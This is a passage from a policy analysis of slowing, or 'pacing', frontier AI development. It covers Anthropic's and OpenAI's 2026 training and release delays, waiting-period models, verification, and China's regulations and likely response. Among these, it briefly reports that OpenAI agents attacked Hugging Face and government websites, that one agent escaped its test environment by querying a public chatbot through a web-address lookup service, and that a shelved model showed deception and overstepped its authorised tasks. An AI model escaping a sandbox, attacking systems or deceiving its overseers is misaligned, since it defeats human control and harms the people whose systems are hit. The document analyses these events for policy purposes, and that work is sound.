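Amodei's idea that democracies should slow only as much as their lead allows suggests a limit that adjusts continuously with the lead. For example, companies might slow by (*L* − *F*)/12, where *L* and *F* are in months. With a six-month lead and a three-month floor, they would start 25 percent slower than normal. If *k* is zero, the lead would shrink to about 4.1 months after a year, and they would then be 9 percent slower than normal. The lead would approach three months but never reach it.

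These numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoffs between the two designs. The fixed promise uses up all three months within a year and then ends suddenly, so companies might prepare to rush development once it ends. The sliding limit avoids the sudden end, but it gives most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous. That time may still be useful if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models.

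Anthropic's February promise applies only if Anthropic leads. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often trade places at the top of rankings, so each could reasonably deny being the leader. Even if all three made this promise, it might never bind any of them.

### Checking that companies comply

Home companies also have to trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until release. Embedded evaluators could make hiding harder because they could see how much computing power a company uses for training, what models it runs internally and how long it waits between finishing a model and using it. An auditor who checks only whether safety controls work might approve a company that is racing at full speed.

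Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving evaluators this kind of access. The accord requires only that auditors check controls, so the other signatories can comply without letting anyone measure how fast they are developing AI. No comparable evaluators work inside Moonshot or DeepSeek, so Americans would have to judge Chinese progress from released models, leaked information and estimates of chip supplies. With verification, American firms could therefore sustain an agreement among themselves but still be unsure when a foreign rival had come close enough that the agreement would end.

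Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent even at home. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can punish them. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees sitting near them would probably apply for one of those employees' jobs eventually, while evaluators paid equally with the industry's money might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

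Paying evaluators is easier than giving them authority. Twenty evaluators at each of the six companies, at $400,000 each, would cost $48 million a year, or about six hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A government could collect that money as a fee and choose the evaluators itself. But only a law could stop a company from withdrawing access when the evaluators found something serious.

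### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf complains more broadly that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. The February policy change supports Karpf's prediction that Anthropic will revise its proposals, but it doesn't show that they are bad, since a common testing rule could help Anthropic and also make its competitors safer. Karpf prefers government enforcement, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

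Others made similar criticisms of the accord. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race could reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before those incidents began.

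These critics are right that a company can't credibly enforce a promise it is free to rewrite. But government control wouldn't by itself solve the problem of foreign free riders, since an American law binds Moonshot's research no more than an American pledge does. Its advantage is that within the United States it could cover Microsoft, Amazon and any start-up that preferred to stay outside a voluntary agreement.

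Some supporters of faster AI think slower frontier development would benefit the industry. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accident can delay development longer than the caution that would have prevented it. The Hugging Face attack led to a California investigation and European demands for documents, and a worse attack might lead a government to stop frontier training altogether.

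If racing adds one percentage point to the monthly chance of an accident that would lead to a 12-month ban, the expected loss is 12 percent of normal progress. The industry would therefore gain from slowing down by 10 percent if that avoided the added risk. If the ban would last only 20 days, as in June, the expected loss is less than 1 percent, and a 10 percent slowdown isn't worth it on these grounds. Governments have reacted fairly mildly so far, so the commercial case for slowing down is weaker than it sounds.

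A single company has even less reason to slow down for this purpose. If six companies contribute equally to the risk, one that slows alone removes only a sixth of it. It saves the industry 2 percent of its progress but gives up 10 percent of its own. All six would gain by slowing together. In this example, a common slowdown is also better for the country. Running 10 percent slower would shorten the American lead by at most 1.2 months each year, while a 12-month ban after an accident could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers kept working.

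## Cases of delayed releases and delayed training

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models in 2026 without waiting for other developers to slow down too. In some cases the company held back a finished model from customers, and in others it delayed its own training or use of a model, which matters more for the American lead in AI.

### Four points where a developer can wait

A developer trains a frontier model, starts using it for its own work (internal deployment), gives it to selected customers, and then releases it to everyone. The developer can delay any of these steps.

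| What the developer delays | Revenue | Capability | Safety | Lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No immediate loss, but the next product comes later | The next model comes later, though other research continues | Time to improve security before a more dangerous model exists | Shorter, unless Chinese progress depends on copying |
| Internal deployment | Little direct loss | AI-assisted research slows down | Less risk of runaway self-improvement or an escape | Shorter, especially if AI does much of the research |
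| Limited release | No sales of the new model | Research continues | No misuse by outsiders, but no help for outside defenders | Same or longer |
| Public release | Sales to selected customers only | Research continues | Defenders can prepare before attackers get the model | Same or longer |

Step 1 of the rival-wins objection, that a measure slows progress at home, therefore applies mainly to the first two rows. The commercial cost is different, because a company that holds back a finished model loses sales at once, while one that postpones training may lose nothing until a competitor has a better product months later.

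### The delays of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The company said it did not plan to release that model to the public.

Defenders had a head start of at most about seven months. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI found about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same family.

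OpenAI's first training pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs and tests continued.

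On September 20, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. It had no permission to use the internet, but it found it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). It also stopped running its most capable models, so this pause reached internal deployment. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the restart on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI had cut off internet access during frontier training, and it did not announce the restart until October 23 (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

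A training pause doesn't necessarily delay a release. Four days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau*, 2026).

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

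Anthropic announced its own delays on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh says this pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

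| Start in 2026 | Developer | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Mythos Preview | No end date |
| June | Anthropic, on government orders | Sale of two models | About 20 days |
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
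| October | OpenAI | Release of a new flagship, after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to seven weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse detection improves |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that the postponement will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, but thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat understates the setback.

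Moving staff might slow Anthropic more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### What happened to the companies afterwards

OpenAI stayed near the top of the rankings. On October 27, GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and on November 17 the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's sales may have done worse, since Fortune described OpenAI's revenue growth in early December as reportedly stagnating. But by then several states had sued the company and OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites, so customers had other reasons to hesitate.

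Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview and the government took two of its models off the market. Growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, though from a much larger base. These figures come from its November 2 securities filing, so they don't reflect the delays it announced later that month.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei's November essay. Investors may not have been rewarding caution, since Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

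Model rankings are too imprecise to detect delays of a few weeks. On Epoch AI's index, two weeks of normal progress adds about half a point and six weeks adds about 1.6, while the uncertainty range for a single model can be 11 points wide.

There is also no comparison group. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had problems, so if its next model had ranked badly, those problems rather than the delay could have been the cause. Anthropic's postponed pretraining cannot affect a product before 2027. Two companies and a handful of short delays show only that neither company suffered an obvious collapse.

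### Rules that would make every developer wait

In June, well before these delays, Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

That month, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also proposed approval before release, on the model of the agency that certifies American aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

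- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Either a public agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to these four risks and protect companies from political favouritism.

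The June proposal would restrict only release, so a developer could keep using a blocked model in its own research. Unlike an aircraft awaiting certification, the model might be able to design its successor. Amodei's November essay proposes a rule that would close this gap by letting the government block internal training and deployment too. It also calls for capability thresholds that a developer may not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

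Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects their decisions to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. A government could approve a model of doubtful safety because it is worried about China, or reject a safe one because it is hostile to the company.

Passing the tests would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability rather than replace it.

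The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power; safety gates, which require a model to meet a standard before development continues; and speed limits, which restrict how much progress developers may make in a given time.

The June approval system is a safety gate. It could hold back an unsafe model indefinitely, but a very safe model could pass quickly, so the gate might not slow the frontier at all. A speed limit makes even a safe model wait. Leicht argues that this delay can be worthwhile because society needs time to adapt. For example, cyberdefenders may need to recover from one model before the next arrives. He wants to use all three approaches in sequence.

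Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the computing power that companies use for capability research, so that more goes to customers and safety work. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

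A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so a cap on American companies alone could let China overtake them unless it also slowed China considerably. Larsen and Dean don't expect the extra year to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Leicht worries that companies could game input limits, for instance by labeling a capability experiment as safety research.

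Leicht also thinks concern about China is no longer enough to stop Congress or the White House from acting alone. If nobody has prepared a careful method by the time they act, he expects them to use blunt ones, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. Such measures would disrupt American developers much more than any delay in 2026.

### A waiting period before AI helps build AI

Under Amodei's speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and safety and security researchers may use the model during that time.

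A waiting period slows research by making researchers rely on an older model. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the AI doing it, and that this ability normally doubles every *d* months. If researchers can use only models at least *w* months old, the doubling time rises to *d*′, where

*d*′ = *d* × 2^(*w*/*d*′).

This is because the newest model is always ahead of the one in use by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*′), so research runs slower by the same factor.

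| Normal doubling time | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months |

The same wait barely affects slow progress but halves the speed of very fast progress. Real research also depends on computing power and how long experiments take, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

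More detailed modelling finds useful but modest delays. Lifland estimates that if the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They find that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because the last model researchers were allowed to use is only slightly worse than the newest one. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped pacing would add a year or two.

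If Chinese developers did not slow down, a two-month loss would use up a quarter to a half of an American lead of four to eight months. The later loss of 3.5 to five months could use up all of a short lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect Chinese developers to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Some slowdown seems likely, but they do not measure how much.

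A 14-day wait would shrink the lead only slightly, but it would also bring little benefit. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses for illustration, 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

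BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to investor pressure to keep up in the race. A law could ease that pressure because American competitors would have to wait too.

The rule would also need a clear trigger. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law covers those with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model slightly every week might argue that no single version qualified.

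A company that waits before using a new model for AI research could also undermine the wait by selling the model in the meantime. A competitor could then use the model for AI research before its maker did, and a Chinese developer could start copying it. A national rule would stop American competitors from using the model this way, but not Chinese ones. The wait therefore protects the lead better if the developer also delays public release.

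### Delaying only releases

Governments could instead let research continue and delay only releases. This would suit a country worried about its lead if its rivals depend heavily on copying public models.

Anthropic's February 2026 account of distillation by Chinese companies suggests that the timing of a release affects how soon competitors can distill the model. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had released the model a month later, MiniMax would have had to wait another month for the model's answers.

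Distillation can also save a follower a lot of work. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training the same medium-sized Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems after extensive reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, while American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning.

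Earlier research found less benefit from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. The smaller models picked up its style but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Distillation seems to work best when the copier already has a capable model and collects a great many good examples, as the leading Chinese companies can.

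Restricting Mythos Preview did not visibly widen the gap in hacking ability. This may be because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump, was widely available. A company probably can't protect much by holding back a model when a competitor sells one nearly as good.

The main weakness of delaying only releases, as with any rule on sales, is that recursive self-improvement can continue inside the laboratory. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

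Delaying releases might even speed up research by freeing computing power that customers would have used. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent for capability research. If postponing a release let the company move a quarter of the customers' share to research, research would have about 7 percent more computing power. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving Meta's computing power in the other direction, from research to running models. Leicht treats this as a possible way to slow frontier AI development.

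Holding back models also leaves people outside the companies with outdated knowledge of AI. If companies kept each model private for six months while research continued at full speed, Congress could be debating rules for a model that the companies had already replaced. Independent researchers would find fewer flaws, and the public would have less warning of what was coming. Confidential reports help, but Leicht worries about how much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

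Eventually, the lost income could slow research too. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have raised them by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost about $550 million, almost as much as the company's operating loss for the whole quarter. A company that size could probably borrow enough to cover a month or two, but a six-month delay would cost more than $3 billion, and investors might start to doubt that they would get their money back.

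## Chinese rules, official statements and forecasts of China's response

How much of its lead the United States would lose by delaying depends partly on what Chinese developers do in the meantime. Step 2 of the rival-wins objection assumes that they would continue at full speed. China already regulates its AI companies, in some respects more tightly than the United States does, and its leaders speak openly about the danger of losing control of AI. But most of its binding rules concern what a chatbot may say, and developers can obey those without slowing their research.

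### Approval before a public launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer must usually carry out a security assessment and register the service. The developer tests the model and sends the results to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It then waits while local and national officials review the results and try the model themselves. The measures also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

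A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks and lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
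| Answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

None of the five groups covers a model's ability to break into computers or escape its operator's control. A model can also do well on these tests and still be easy to misuse. DeepSeek serves the Chinese public, so it has to satisfy the content rules. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common method of getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

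Evidence on how long approval takes is patchy. Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months in 2023, and Abiri reports that most later models were approved in weeks. But an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons nobody made clear, and that the process took months. The CAC registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but these totals don't show how long each company waited. Politics can also delay approval. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was delaying AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones, because of the trade dispute with Washington.

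For step 2, what a developer may do while waiting matters more than how long the wait lasts. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese laboratory that waits six months for registration can still use the new model in its own work and train the next one. An American laboratory could do the same under a safety test that applied only to sales. The delay kept ERNIE Bot from Chinese customers, but there is no sign that it set Baidu's research back by close to six months.

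### Plans for losing control of AI

Chinese regulators have also written about the dangers that worry Amodei. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces these warnings through several official documents. A safety framework from September 2024, issued under the CAC's guidance, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

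Xi's remark is the best evidence of what the leadership wants, because Chinese officials have to take their direction from him, but it sets no specific requirement for developers. The frameworks are more detailed, but they are guidance and lack the force of the Interim Measures. Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 come closer to a working rule. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at spotting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Improper behaviour would include an OpenAI-style break-in, but a developer could satisfy the guidelines by improving its monitoring, without slowing any training.

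China may adopt firmer rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That could include training, in which case these would be the first Chinese standards to directly affect frontier research. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. Officials are probably working on the standards, but the announcement is weak evidence that the standards will slow AI developers.

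### What Moonshot removed and what it released

Moonshot has given the clearest example of restraint by a Chinese developer. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). It did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33.

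With the removal, the model failed 19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5 percent, but it was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. Its score rose by 48 points, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot published the weights on November 4 anyway. Anyone with enough computing power can now train some of the missing ability back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model shares its base with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and differs mainly in later training. Most hobbyists couldn't retrain a model that size, but a well-funded criminal group or a government probably could.

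The episode shows that a Chinese company will accept a worse score on a prominent test for the sake of safety. It doesn't suggest that Moonshot would match an American slowdown. According to Maier, the company gave Kimi K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, even as it reduced one dangerous skill. Nothing in the announcement attributes that reduction to an order from Beijing, so the episode isn't evidence of government policy.

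Other Chinese companies are openly pursuing the kind of research that Amodei most wants to slow. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but think much less about systems far beyond it. If so, they may see little reason to hold back. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but these covered areas such as testing and data security, not the pace of development.

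### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually blunt warning about AI. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an explainer on the journal's website, repeated the passage word for word.

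Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The journal would hardly print and repeat such a claim if the leadership dismissed it as alarmist. But the byline gives no office or title, and a journal essay does not bind regulators. The translation is also somewhat uncertain. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

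The warning is one sentence in a long essay that never proposes slowing down. The essay calls for red lines that no one may cross and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. It also calls for governments to give industry room to experiment and to let each country choose how it regulates. It criticizes "individual countries" for export controls that split the AI supply chain, and argues that the resulting mistrust blocks joint work on military AI and risk assessment. For now it recommends cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that followed this essay would probably talk to Washington about AI accidents, but would not start with a limit on training.

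### Reactions to the American call for a slowdown

The Chinese press was scornful when American executives called for a slowdown in September. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, carried another Global Times attack, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

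The Global Times is a poor guide to policy because it is a nationalist tabloid, often harsher than the government, and is aimed partly at foreign readers. The government's own statement, from Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, was milder. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good global governance of AI, and did not say whether China would slow down.

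Besides proposing a slowdown, Amodei's essay called for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These proposals gave Beijing other reasons to object, so its reaction is weak evidence of how China would receive an American slowdown that came without new restrictions on Chinese companies.

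In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University predicts that safety tests and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves", because established companies can absorb the cost. This is the reverse of step 2. The two claims can't both be true of the same rule, but each side could believe its own and refuse to move.

The newspaper also argued that Anthropic's behaviour revealed its real intentions, since the company was buying huge amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work. That was a reasonable point in September, but it became weaker at the end of November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. No Chinese developer is known to have paused training in response to this or to OpenAI's two pauses. But OpenAI's pauses were short, and Anthropic's was only days old in early December, so a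 laboratory in Beijing could hardly have changed its plans in that time.

### The incident hotline

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced one practical measure, a channel for reporting AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Because both governments publicly agreed to it, the announcement is better evidence of Chinese policy than any newspaper report.

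The agreement is still thin. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

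An AI hotline could stop Beijing from mistaking an escaped American agent for an attack, and it could build some of the trust that a limit on training would need, but it gives neither side a reason to train more slowly. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles for decades.

On November 20, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting was short and added little. Until China describes these guardrails, Trump's statement is better evidence of what he wants to announce than of what Xi has accepted.

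### What experts expect

No published survey, forecasting question or war game from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly addressed whether China would match, ignore or exploit an American slowdown. The closest exercises cover the AI race more generally.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose what to research and negotiate with one another, while facilitators decide how events unfold. International agreements came up often, as did doubts about whether they would hold. The findings are based on the facilitators' experience of the sessions, so they describe patterns and don't include how often the Chinese team slowed down.

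*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When its two endings split, a Chinese developer is two months behind the American leader. In one ending, the Americans slow down and China keeps going. The United States stays ahead because the government moves other American companies' computing power to the leading laboratory, raising that laboratory's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. The scenario shows one way to slow down without losing the lead. The AI Futures Project chose China's response, so the scenario is not evidence that China would keep going.

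The results of any war game depend partly on its rules and on what its players already believe. If the players have read for years that China will never slow down, the Chinese team will probably race, whatever officials in Beijing would do. A game that rewards teams for reaching advanced AI first will produce racing, and one with an easy way to check compliance will produce more deals. Repeating a game 43 times makes its patterns clearer, but it doesn't make the players more representative of the Chinese leadership.

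Forecasting questions have a different weakness. A question about whether China would announce a matching limit within six months of an American one could be settled only if the United States went first, and Trump has said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Without an American limit, forecasters would get no feedback, and no one could tell the good ones from the bad.

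The remaining sources are individual experts' judgements. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means* (2026) gathered its experts' assessments within two days of Amodei's essay. Such commentary can describe possible outcomes, but it has no sample from which to estimate their likelihood. Amodei told CBS that the possibility of China not slowing was the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal. Salib doubts that China would accept a permanent second place, while Lifland and his colleagues expect Chinese progress to slow whatever Beijing decides.

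Abiri argues that fear of losing the race has held back regulation in both countries, and that each government's haste gives the other an excuse not to regulate. This gives some reason to hope that an American slowdown would make it easier for China to slow down too. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos endangered China's critical infrastructure. If fear of American models is driving Chinese development, slower American progress should ease some of the pressure. But if Beijing mainly wants prosperity or the prestige of leading, it would be more likely to see an American slowdown as an opportunity.

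### How much the response matters

The difference between these forecasts is easier to judge in months. Suppose the two countries would normally advance equally fast, but American developers move at three-quarters of their normal speed for a year.

| Chinese response | Chinese progress in the year | Loss of American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the slowdown | 9 months | None |
| Carries on, with less to copy | 10.5 months | 1.5 months |
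| Carries on unaffected | 12 months | 3 months |
| Speeds up by 10 percent | 13.2 months | 4.2 months |

(The second row assumes that half of the American loss passes to China, and the 10 percent in the last row is invented.)

The United States would stay ahead in every row if its lead is eight months, but would lose the lead in the last two rows if it is three months. The chance that China would exploit a slowdown therefore matters most if the low estimates of the lead are right.

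Chinese developers would struggle to speed up much at short notice. They are short of advanced chips and presumably already use most of those they can get, so an American pause would not let them run many more experiments. Beijing could still spend more on chip factories or pool computing power from several companies, and looser American export controls would make a sprint easier. China also seems unlikely to match a pause without an agreement and some way to verify it, given what the Chinese press and *Qiushi* have said about American motives. The outcomes in the two middle rows are therefore more likely, and which one occurs depends less on what Beijing says than on how much Chinese laboratories still learn from American models.
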